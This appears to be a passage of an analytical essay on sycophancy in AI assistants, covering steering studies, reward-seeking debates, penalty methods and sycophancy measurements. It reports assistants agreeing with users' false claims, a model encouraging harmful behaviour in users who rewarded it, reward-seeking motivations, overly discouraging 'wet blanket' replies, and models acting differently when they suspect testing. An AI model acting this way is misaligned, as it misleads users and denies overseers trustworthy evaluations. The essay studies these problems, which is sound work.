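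Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the tension between the two may have eased since 2022, but their results cannot show how strong it is in current assistants. More recent findings by Cheng and colleagues suggest that assistants that are cautious about obvious dangers are not necessarily cautious about everyday wrongs such as copying a signature, which raters looking for crimes like bank robbery might never have come across.

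Refusing can also be unsafe. An assistant that declined to discuss medicines would score well with a rater looking only for harmful content, but the user might still stop taking their medicine without having heard any reason to call their doctor first.

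## Whether the assistant has a conflict of values or a trained bias

The fourth premise is that an assistant is disposed towards honesty and harm avoidance as well as towards pleasing people, and that the pressure to win approval conflicts with the first two. Whether this is true depends on the meaning of "conflict", which can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of conflict

Suppose a user is writing a pub quiz and tells an assistant, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Make the question more fun." The capital is Canberra, and the assistant gets this right when asked directly, but it rewrites the question and leaves Sydney as the answer.

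| Meaning | In the quiz example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting signals | Some ratings in training favoured going along with such users, and others favoured correcting them | Ratings or reward models that rank the same two responses in opposite orders |
| Competing dispositions | The assistant's knowledge makes "Canberra" more likely, and the user's statement makes "Sydney" more likely | Changing one influence shifts the response while the other stays the same |
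| Conflict of aims | The assistant aims both to be honest and to please, and has to give up one | It pursues each aim by new means in new situations, prefers responses that serve both, and sacrifices some of one for more of the other |

Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers gave opposite verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the training data contained conflicting signals. But training can turn such signals into a single rule, such as helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones, and an assistant that followed that rule would have no conflict of values.

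A compass near a magnet is a simple case of two competing influences. The Earth's field turns the needle north, the magnet turns it aside, and the needle comes to rest somewhere in between without the compass having to make a choice.

The quiz example can work in a similar way. Let k be the pull of the assistant's knowledge and s the pull of the user's statement:

P(Canberra) = 1 / (1 + e^−(k − s))

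If k is 3 and the user suggests nothing, the assistant names Canberra 95 per cent of the time. A tentative suggestion of Sydney (s = 2) lowers this to 73 per cent, and an insistent one (s = 4) to 27 per cent. On a subject the assistant knows better (k = 5), it still answers correctly 73 per cent of the time when the user is equally insistent. These numbers are invented, but real assistants behave somewhat like this. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested could name the author of a famous poem when asked, yet often repeated a user's wrong attribution.

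Preference training doesn't seem to have removed the pull towards honesty either. It could have, because Schwartz observed that people tend to care less about values they are blocked from pursuing. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, models made more true remarks after preference training than before it, at least when they answered without reasoning first.

Schwartz's theory is about conflicts between aims. For example, a person who gives up power to keep her friends loses something she was pursuing. Competing dispositions satisfy the fourth premise as worded, but they don't support a close comparison with people.

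### Whether agreement and praise have separate causes

Behaviour alone cannot establish that two dispositions are at work, because one complicated rule could produce the same percentages. Researchers can learn more by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, averaged these over responses that showed a certain behaviour and over responses that did not, and took the difference:

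w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers then added a multiple of it to the activations h while the model was answering:

h′ = h + α × w

Researchers call this method steering. If the direction affects the behaviour, a positive α should make the behaviour more common and a negative α should make it rarer.

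Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions for agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and exaggerated praise of the user. Their main tests used simple arithmetic and facts. In one example, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for false and warranted agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. On average across layers, steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the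 rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1 point. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rates of the two forms of agreement by at most 7.9.

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger than the evidence that agreement with true claims is separate from agreement with false ones. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If a single internal control governed all agreement, turning it up could therefore only have increased agreement with false claims, and turning it down would mainly have reduced agreement with true ones. The main steering tests measured these two effects, so their results would have looked the same whether the model had one control or two.

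A harder test avoids much of this problem. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its responses and correctly agreed with true claims in 6.2 per cent, which left more room for both rates to change. Steering still affected its target more than the other behaviours, 4.5 times as much when the target was false agreement and 2.9 times as much when it was warranted agreement. The results were mixed in longer conversations. Steering towards false agreement made the model give in to the user 0.26 turns earlier, while steering towards warranted agreement did so by only 0.02 turns, but both kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position.

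The two directions may diverge partly because the model's activations encode whether the claim is true. That would still be consistent with competing dispositions. If the activations distinguish a false claim from a true one but the response endorses both, then the response followed the user's claim despite contrary information available inside the model.

Agreement and praise can vary independently in an assistant even if both come from a general aim to please. A waiter who wants a good tip may compliment customers and laugh at their jokes, and a manager who bans the compliments will not stop the laughter, though both have the same motive. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results count against a single internal mechanism controlling all sycophancy, but not against a common cause earlier in the process. The researchers also looked only for linear directions, and had no natural conversations in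 which to test praise.

### Two assistants that give the same flattering answers

Two assistants that learned from raters who like agreement could give the same responses for different reasons. One might have a fixed habit of going along with whatever the user states, while the other predicts what its judge will like and produces that. If both leave Sydney as the answer in the pub quiz and respond identically to every other request in training, no one could tell them apart from their past answers.

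Changing the judge can. Someone tells both assistants, without training them any further, that a geography teacher will score the next answer and take off marks for errors. The assistant with the habit still writes Sydney, while the one that predicts its judge now writes Canberra. The second assistant has not become more honest, because it would go back to Sydney as soon as the old raters returned. (If developers retrained both assistants on the teacher's scores, both would learn to write Canberra, and the difference would disappear.)

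With a real assistant, the result of this test could have another explanation. People expect teachers to care about facts, so a model might have a habit of answering more carefully whenever a prompt mentions a teacher. A judge with an odd belief would give a clearer result. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that Australia's capital is Melbourne, and the assistants can work this out only from the marks the judge gave on related questions. "Melbourne" is false and contradicts the user, so neither honesty nor a habit of agreeing with the user would lead to it. An assistant that gave this answer would very probably be predicting what its judge would approve.

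Neither of these assistants has a conflict of aims. The first follows a habit, and the second aims only to win approval. The second would have a conflict only if it also aimed to be honest. It would then look for an answer that was both true and welcome, for instance by joking that Sydney is the trap answer every team will fall for. If the judge would not reward any such answer, the assistant would have to give up either marks or accuracy, and how often it gave up each would show how much weight it gave to the two aims.

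### Whether training on reward produces reward-seeking

Researchers disagree about whether training is more likely to give an assistant a conflict of values or a bias. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that systems trained on reward do not necessarily seek it. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an assistant would prefer a high rating for an unhelpful answer to a low rating for a helpful one.

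Turner's argument starts from what reward does in training. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system's parameters, not something the system receives as a person receives wages. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act. In Turner's example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens the robot's computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button changes its parameters, it still has little reason to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its computations about rubbish, not the button.

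Turner argues that training can select for systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that pursue it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals whose aim is to pass on genes. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with it. If a system earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. If an assistant's agreeable answers earned high ratings, training could equally have strengthened agreement, a warm tone or attention to what raters like.

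Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward, including PPO, a common choice for RLHF. He allowed that systems might come to value reward weakly, and noted that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. This omission matters for assistants because Turner's robot begins with no concept of buttons, whereas a language model has been trained on text about raters, rewards and machines that pursue reward. Computations about what a rater wants may therefore occur early in training, and reward can strengthen them too. Turner has since accepted this point, but he still expects that ordinary training will not produce a system that values reward above all else.

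Others think that some training will make models seek reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points to early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking, and widens the category to include systems that aim to have each of their actions reinforced, or to be deployed. The argument for expecting such systems is that "do whatever scores well" is a simple aim that works in every training task, whereas a model without it would have to learn separate habits for different tasks. Anders, the main author of another LessWrong post, thinks the most likely kind seeks reward within the current task, particularly if models train alongside other models or on live use,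 but says that the outcome is not obvious.

The argument from simplicity is incomplete. Aiming to score well is simple, but a model with that aim still has to learn what its judges like. If nearly all of them like agreement, a habit of agreeing is just as simple and works just as well. Predicting what the judge likes has an advantage when judges differ and the model can tell which kind it faces.

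The experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for doing so, met that condition. The model may have been predicting what each user would reward. But because it had trained on both groups, it could also have learned two habits, one for users who seem dependent and one for everyone else. Testing it on a kind of user it hadn't met in training would better distinguish these explanations.

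Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misalignment in current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. If that is right, today's assistants may be a mixture of the two in the thought experiment, with many habits of pleasing people and some ability to work out who is judging them.

### Whether models reproduce Schwartz's circle

If assistants had values like people's, those values might also oppose one another in the same pattern. Several studies have looked for Schwartz's values in language models, using different methods and getting quite different results.

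*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks like the most direct study. They took 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle and wrote three scenarios for each. In one scenario, which sets power against universalism, a country plans a huge water project at the expense of nations downstream. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each answered 1,440 questions based on these scenarios, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a value.

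The study cannot show whether the values that conflict in people also conflict in models, because the researchers assumed they do when they chose the pairs. A test would also need pairs of neighbouring values, to see whether models combine these more easily.

Some of the results fit Schwartz's circle poorly, because on his account one would expect neighbouring values to rise and fall together. Between a standard values questionnaire and the concrete dilemmas, tradition gained priority in all ten models and conformity lost priority in nine, even though the two values share a wedge of the circle. Benevolence rose in all ten, while its neighbour universalism fell in eight. The scenarios may explain part of this, since each value appeared in different stories and was weighed against different values.

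The models also changed their priorities easily. When the researchers asked a model to argue for one side, argue for the other or decide neutrally, its scores fell in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a single value as supreme, that value came first every time, even when it was power or hedonism. But when a prompt invited criticism of a value, all ten models criticised achievement and power, and none turned against self-direction or universalism overall. The models can therefore argue for almost any value on request, but they have defaults that some kinds of pressure do not remove.

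Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, found a different kind of instability when they gave nine models 3,302 moral dilemmas that escalate over five steps. Three language models, two of them among the nine, labelled the value behind each option. The nine models generally favoured and disfavoured the same values throughout, with care for others consistently among the favourites, but the strength of these preferences shifted. The researchers also report that preferences were intransitive, which means a model might, for example, choose care over fairness, fairness over loyalty, and loyalty over care.

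Wu and colleagues infer from this loop of preferences that the models rely on local rules of thumb instead of stable principles. The loop would be strange if each value had a fixed weight and the stakes were always equal, but the stakes differ if each pair of values comes up in different stories. Someone with quite stable values might put care before fairness when a child is ill, and loyalty before care when a friend's secret is at risk and the harm is small. Intransitivity therefore counts against a fixed ranking of values, but not against having values.

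Schwartz's circle of values appears inside models. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found directions for his ten values by averaging activations, the same method Vennemeyer and colleagues used. They collected responses to 26,334 real user queries, both with and without an instruction to prioritise a value, and for each value found the direction common to both conditions. Reducing the ten directions in Qwen2.5-7B to two dimensions kept 72.5 per cent of the variation and grouped the values much as Schwartz does. The match with his four broad groups was fairly strong (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), and the match for the ten separate values was better than chance.

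This may show only that the model has learned how human values fit together. People who write about freedom also tend to write about novelty, and stories often set ambition against kindness. A model has to learn these patterns to predict such text well, but it could do so without holding the values itself, as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. The method may also have contributed to the circle. Another model used Schwartz's definitions to decide which responses expressed each value. If it often found benevolence and universalism in the same responses, the two averages would overlap and the directions would lie close together.

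Han and colleagues interpret the shared directions as representing the meaning of values. They also tested whether value directions affect what the model does. Adding a value's direction, whether it was found with or without the instruction, raised the model's questionnaire scores for that value. In a separate benchmark, steering towards power increased power-seeking, while steering towards benevolence reduced it. Amplifying the artificial neurons that line up with a shared direction also made the model express the value more. These results show that the model uses its knowledge of values, but not that it has the values, since a novelist's knowledge of values also affects what the characters do. Better evidence would be that, in choices where nobody asks the model to express a value, it is regularly less likely to pursue one value when it is pursuing the opposite one.

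The circle may also depend on starting with Schwartz's categories. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead extracted the values that text written by language models seemed to express. They then measured these values in 33 models, each with 21 different prompts that assigned it certain values, for 693 combinations in total. The results produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Ye and colleagues report that these factors describe models better than Schwartz's values do and better predict which models are safer.

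The better fit is not surprising, because the categories came from models' own text. The 693 combinations also came from only 33 models, so the factors may partly reflect the roles in the prompts. Still, if assistants had simply adopted the human system of values, Schwartz's categories should have fit about as well. The fourth premise does not require Schwartz's categories to fit, because honesty and approval could conflict in an assistant whose other values were nothing like a person's.

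### Human values are also inferred

Nobody observes human values directly either. Schwartz inferred them from questionnaires, and people infer each other's values from what they say and do. So it may seem unfair to treat this evidence as a sign of values in people but of a trained bias in an assistant.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models do have values, though not the diverse values of people. They define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgements across contexts, and infer these from behaviour. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers varied between runs but stayed around a fairly stable average. Most models were further from the closest national group than any two national groups were from each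 other.

Some of their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. To illustrate how models stick to their preferences, they use a task in which a model predicts the emoji that goes with a post, but a model could keep giving the same wrong emoji without having any values. They also emphasise that many models vary less than the population of any country. That is to be expected, because a model's answers all come from one system, while a country's come from different people.

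The objection is still right that inference is not a defect. An assistant's willingness to play a miser on request does not prove that it has no values, since an actor can do the same. Its values should be judged by how it behaves when nobody has given it a role. If values are only stable preferences, many assistants have some, and an assistant whose tendency to be honest competes with its tendency to agree has a value conflict in that limited sense.

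However, people usually rely on more than stable answers when they attribute values to one another. A person who values honesty may check a doubtful fact before passing it on, admit a mistake nobody noticed, or lose a sale by mentioning a fault. The same aim explains acts that otherwise have little in common, including some that leave the person worse off. Researchers could look for this pattern by giving an assistant unfamiliar tasks and judges, and by varying how much approval it loses for answering honestly. None of the studies of Schwartz's values described here did so. The evidence supports the fourth premise if it refers to competing dispositions, but whether any assistant has to give up one aim for another is still unknown.

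## What changes when the source of approval is changed

If approval makes an assistant agree with users who are wrong, changing who approves, or what they approve of, should make it do so less often. Any sycophancy that remains must have another source, such as the text the model was first trained on or a failure to detect the user's error.

A fall in sycophancy is not enough to confirm that human approval was the source of sycophancy, because a heavy penalty on agreement will reduce it wherever it came from. A more informative test is to train the same starting model with the original approval signal and with an altered one, then compare the results. If sycophancy does not fall under the altered signal, approval may still be the source, because the new judge may happen to like the same answers as the old one.

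### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Suppose a user writes, "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds, so a tiny bowl is fine for mine." Goldfish can remember things for months. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making agreement with such a belief more common. It subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

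corrected reward of y = r(y) − λ × A(y)

As before, A is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. To find λ, let M₁ be the average of e^(β r) over the original model's agreeing responses and M₀ the average over its corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreeing by M₁/M₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by e^(−βλ), so the two effects cancel when e^(−βλ) × M₁/M₀ = 1. Solving for λ gives

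λ = max{ 0, (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀) }

The maximum ensures that λ is never negative, so there is no penalty if training would already make agreement rarer. The table applies the formula to the earlier hypothetical rewards, for a model that agrees with the false belief 30 per cent of the time before training.

| Rewards | β | Agreement after ordinary training | λ | Agreement with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
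| Agreeing responses lead by 0.41 | 1 | 39% | 0.41 | 30% |
| Agreeing responses lead by 0.41 | 5 | 76% | 0.41 | 30% |
| Corrections lead by 0.41 | 5 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Agreeing responses score 1; nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5 | 0.1 | 31% | 0.37 | 30% |
| Same as the row above | 1 | 7% | 0 | 7% |

Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, the penalty gives the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Every agreeing response loses the same amount, so the penalty does not change which corrections the model prefers over other corrections. If raters liked clear and friendly explanations, the model still learns to write them.

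The penalty also leaves the original 30 per cent in place. It removes only the agreement that this round of training would have added, which makes it a good illustration of the prediction. In the second row, 46 of the 76 percentage points come from the reward, and the other 30 were there before anyone's approval entered this stage. (Earlier rounds of training might still have put them there.)

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, chosen so that agreement does not rise on average. But in the earlier example of 100 prompts, the overall rate of agreement hardly changed at β = 5, so the single λ would be almost zero. The model would still agree with most of the false beliefs on the 35 prompts where raters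 leaned towards agreement.

Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The detector could be another language model or a small classifier, but it has to catch implied agreement too. The user will probably take "Plenty of owners keep goldfish in bowls" as support for the myth, even though the reply does not repeat it. If the detector misses replies like this, training will make them more common, because they get the raters' approval without the penalty. The developers also need to know whether the user's belief is false, or they will penalise the assistant for agreeing with users who are right.

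Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not train a model with the penalty. They say reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and the harder question is whether developers can reduce it without losing the other benefits of preference training.

### A penalty tested on poems

An earlier experiment came close to testing the idea. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify sycophantic responses from the reward model's activations. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaling the score so that it varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

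In their test, a language model called OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on each poem three times, once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after "I really like the poem", and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive. The researchers measured how often each statement of opinion made the feedback more positive than the neutral version, then subtracted the rate for "dislike" from the rate for "like". The difference would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that followed it completely.

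The researchers generated up to 32 responses to each request and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more responses, the gap grew with the original reward model, UltraRM, but shrank with the penalty. The same language model wrote the responses in both cases, so the difference must come from the scoring.

The growing gap under the original reward is the better evidence about what causes sycophancy. It shows that selecting responses for the approval this reward model predicts made them more sycophantic than the language model's unselected responses. The shrinking gap shows that the penalty works, but the penalty would probably have reduced sycophancy from any source. That result is not merely circular, though, because GPT-4 measured the gap without using the probe.

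The experiment covers only a small part of the problem. Papadatos and Freedman chose feedback on users' work because Sharma and colleagues had already found that selecting responses by reward made this form of sycophancy worse, though it reduced agreement with wrong answers. GPT-4 compared how positive the feedback was, not whether it was accurate, so part of the gap may be tact towards someone who loves the poem. The researchers selected among finished responses without training the language model. During training, a model could learn to write flattery that the probe doesn't detect, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

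Replacing approval with examples of good behaviour has also had limited success. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt by Wei and colleagues, who trained four language models on answers that stayed correct whatever opinion the user expressed. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20 per cent on survey questions like those used in training, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about philosophy or politics.

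### Replacing human raters with an automated judge

UltraRM was trained partly on comparisons made by other AI models, so the approval in the poem experiment was not entirely human. An AI judge that works from written grading criteria (a rubric) has no feelings to protect and has never held the user's mistaken belief. If sycophancy came only from raters' social instincts, an AI judge should not reward it.

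Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this as well as analysing human comparisons. They started with 3,602 values derived from a study of what AI assistants express in real conversations. They looked for values that would lead an AI judge to prefer sycophantic responses and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that favoured its opposite. The instructions to Claude Opus did not mention sycophancy.

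Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under the second rubric, a reply telling the goldfish owner that a bowl is fine would score higher than a polite correction.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, separately under each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, a separate grader checked how often each version endorsed, or failed to challenge, a claim it should have challenged.

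| What the judge rewarded | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The value, such as supportiveness (20 rubrics) | 39.88% |
| No particular value | 37.89% |
| The opposite of the value (20 rubrics) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value led to more inappropriate agreement than the rubric that suppressed it. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points, and was 4 points for social harmony. Everything else in the training was the same, so this is direct evidence that what the judge approves of affects how often the model agrees. Removing human raters is therefore not enough to remove the pressure to agree. The idea that support means not contradicting people is common in human writing, so an AI judge can learn it without a human rater.

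The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. The researchers had selected the 20 values because they were likely to produce the effect. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasising a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The rubric for social harmony was also close to an explicit instruction to be sycophantic, so it is unsurprising that the model learned some sycophancy.

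The size of the effect fits the prediction less well. The model agreed inappropriately in 37 per cent of cases even when the judge rewarded the opposite of supportiveness or social harmony, so most of its sycophancy on this test did not depend on which rubric the judge used.

One possible reason is that Meta had already trained the model to follow instructions, and this earlier approval may have left a tendency that 1,000 further steps could not undo. The average difference between the paired rubrics grew from 1.7 points after 500 steps to 3 after 1,000, so longer training might have produced a larger effect. A model this small may also have failed to recognise many of the false claims. The grader counted a failure to challenge a claim as inappropriate agreement even if the model could not tell that the claim was false, whereas Shapira and colleagues exclude mistakes of ignorance. This difference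 affects the comparison with social pressure, because someone who believes the goldfish myth and repeats it to a friend has not given in to pressure.

Developers can also replace the judge with an automatic check of the answer. A unit test checks that a program gives the right output, and a proof checker verifies that a proof is valid. Pleasing the user does not improve the result of either check. According to Shapira and colleagues, a reward like this should favour agreement with an error only if the check is badly specified. They also think their analysis supports replacing human ratings with feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight. The rubric experiment is a reason for caution about rules and AI judges, since either can reward agreement if the wording encourages it. Most requests where flattery is tempting, such as feedback on a poem or advice after a quarrel, have no automatic check.

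### Written rules as another source of approval

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to behave. On a page about protecting users' well-being, Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear so that they feel good in the moment. By this definition, a response can fail because it pleased the user in the same way that got it an immediate thumbs-up.

A written rule affects an assistant's behaviour only if it affects the training. Developers can bring rules into training by scoring responses on how well they follow them, which makes the rules another source of approval. OpenAI was already doing this when it trained the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. When rules are used this way, their influence depends on how much weight the developers give them relative to the other reward signals.

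Rules against flattery can also make an assistant too negative. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The same tests found slightly more of what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Such a response would tell the goldfish owner about the myth and add a lecture on irresponsible pet keeping. Anthropic doesn't attribute either change to a particular rule or method. Measuring both makes sense because an assistant could improve its sycophancy score simply by being less pleasant.

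### Measurements of recent models

The assistants people use differ widely in how often they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work or worked at Meta, tested 14 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta on the same set of messages and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Training an assistant partly on approval evidently does not always make it highly sycophantic, although the test cannot show why the lowest rates were low.

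The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear otherwise. The average rate was 34 per cent when the user signalled little openness to disagreement and 14 per cent when the user signalled a lot. One would expect this from an assistant trained on approval, since closed-minded users are the most likely to punish a correction, but also from a model that imitates human conversation, because people avoid arguing with those who won't listen.

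Telling the models about the user had a similar effect. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase. The models were not trained between the two tests, so approval could have contributed only through dispositions they already had. A developer might therefore reduce sycophancy somewhat by limiting what the assistant knows about the user, without changing the source of approval.

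In the independent study *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether the narrator had done something wrong. The researchers then replayed the exchange with one added line from the user, asked for the verdict again, and compared the result with a replay without that line. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user disputed the answer without saying what the right one was.

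The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict because of the added line, in percentage points.

| | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

How easily a model gives way to an opinion barely predicts how easily it gives way to a challenge. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, whereas rankings based on different wordings of the same kind of pressure correlated at above 0.8. When sycophancy is reduced to a single score, which of two models looks better can therefore depend on what the user says in the test.

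How Anthropic's two Sonnet models compare depends on what the user does. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's results agree when the user disputes the answer, with the effect falling from 15.2 points in Sonnet 4.6 to 4 in Sonnet 5. But when the user states an opinion, the effect rises from 2.9 to 25.5 points. The two sets of results need not contradict each other, because Anthropic may have tested other situations.

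A changed verdict is also not always sycophantic, because the stories have no agreed right answer in this study and someone undecided about a moral question can reasonably be swayed by another person's view. The models changed their answers most on stories where their own verdicts were already mixed. On ten stories where Sonnet 5's own verdicts were split fairly evenly, the user's opinion changed its answer 92 percentage points more often. The opinion still had a 17.5-point effect on stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, and that effect is harder to justify as open-mindedness.

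Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable shift in either case. This could reflect well-grounded confidence or stubbornness, and it is impossible to tell which from moral stories. Huang and Zhang also gave the models arithmetic problems, where it is clear who is right. Under pressure, one model changed its answers by redoing the calculation and correcting its own mistakes, while another gave in, abandoning correct answers without showing any working.

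None of these measurements isolates the effect of changing the source of approval, because developers change many things between one model and the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports several differences from Opus 5. The new model was better at coding and mathematics and slightly more even-handed on political questions. It gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests, mainly when asked about illegal substances. It handled longer conversations about biological weapons better and those about surveillance worse. If its sycophancy also changed, nobody outside the company could tell whether a new rater, a new rubric or a more knowledgeable model was responsible.

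Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced it more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use.

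For sycophancy, the suspicion is that the assistant behaves differently when its judge is an examiner instead of a user. An assistant that predicts what its judge wants would correct the goldfish owner if it thought an examiner was watching, but might still tell a real owner that the bowl is fine. A low sycophancy score would then show that the assistant can recognise an examiner who values honesty. Independent tests have the same problem, because a scripted disagreement followed by a request for a one-word verdict looks so unlike an ordinary conversation that the assistant could recognise it as a test.

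## Where the comparison with social pressure fails

The standards of whoever judges an assistant's answers can change how often it agrees with people who are wrong, much as other people's standards change what a person says. But a person can usually see a sanction coming and has something to lose by it, and the people who impose it may remember what the person said earlier. Preference training lacks some of these conditions and has others only in a different form.

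### When nobody compares the answers

Two people who own a bakery together disagree about opening on Sundays. Each privately asks a mutual friend, who tells each of them that they are right. The friend stays popular until the owners find out. They may then call the friend two-faced, which is close to the kind of sanction Schwartz describes, where people point out that someone's act is inconsistent with the values they profess.

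If the two owners ask an assistant in separate conversations, a rater who sees only one conversation can tell whether the reply is clear and sensible, but not whether the assistant told the other owner the opposite. This is a realistic concern, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often told both parties to a dispute that they were not at fault.

Suppose that agreeing with an owner earns one point of goodwill and disagreeing earns nothing. A friend who gives both owners the same opinion earns one point in total, while a friend who agrees with each of them earns two. If q is the chance that the owners compare notes, and c is the goodwill the friend then loses, agreeing with both is worth

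2 − q × c

Consistency is the better policy when the chance of discovery (q) multiplied by the points lost if discovered (c) is greater than 1. If the friend would lose five points, the chance of discovery must exceed 20 per cent. When developers train an assistant on ratings of separate conversations, q is zero, so agreeing with both owners always scores higher. The training can therefore reward inconsistency that the owners would punish in a friend.

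People can keep their audiences apart too. A candidate who promises tenants lower rents and landlords higher ones may win both votes if the two groups never talk. Developers can also raise q, for example by showing a rater both conversations or by subtracting reward when the assistant sides with everyone. The difference therefore comes from how developers usually collect judgements, which they could change. Among people, however, discovery is an everyday risk even when nobody arranges it.

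This difference weakens the comparison with Schwartz's claim about sanction, but not the comparison with his claim that people attain some values only through others' approval. The friend can depend on the owners' goodwill without contradicting anything.

### Two reasons to go along with a group

People avoid many social sanctions by imagining how others will react before they answer. An AI assistant's tendencies, however, come from earlier human ratings, so it could please people out of habit, without predicting their reactions.

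What people say in a conversation still influences models that are no longer in training. Whether this resembles social pressure depends on why the models give in to what people say. Psychologists faced the same question about people in the 1950s, after Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was easy to see, but each participant had to answer in front of a group who were secretly working for Asch and had just given a wrong answer. Participants sometimes repeated it.

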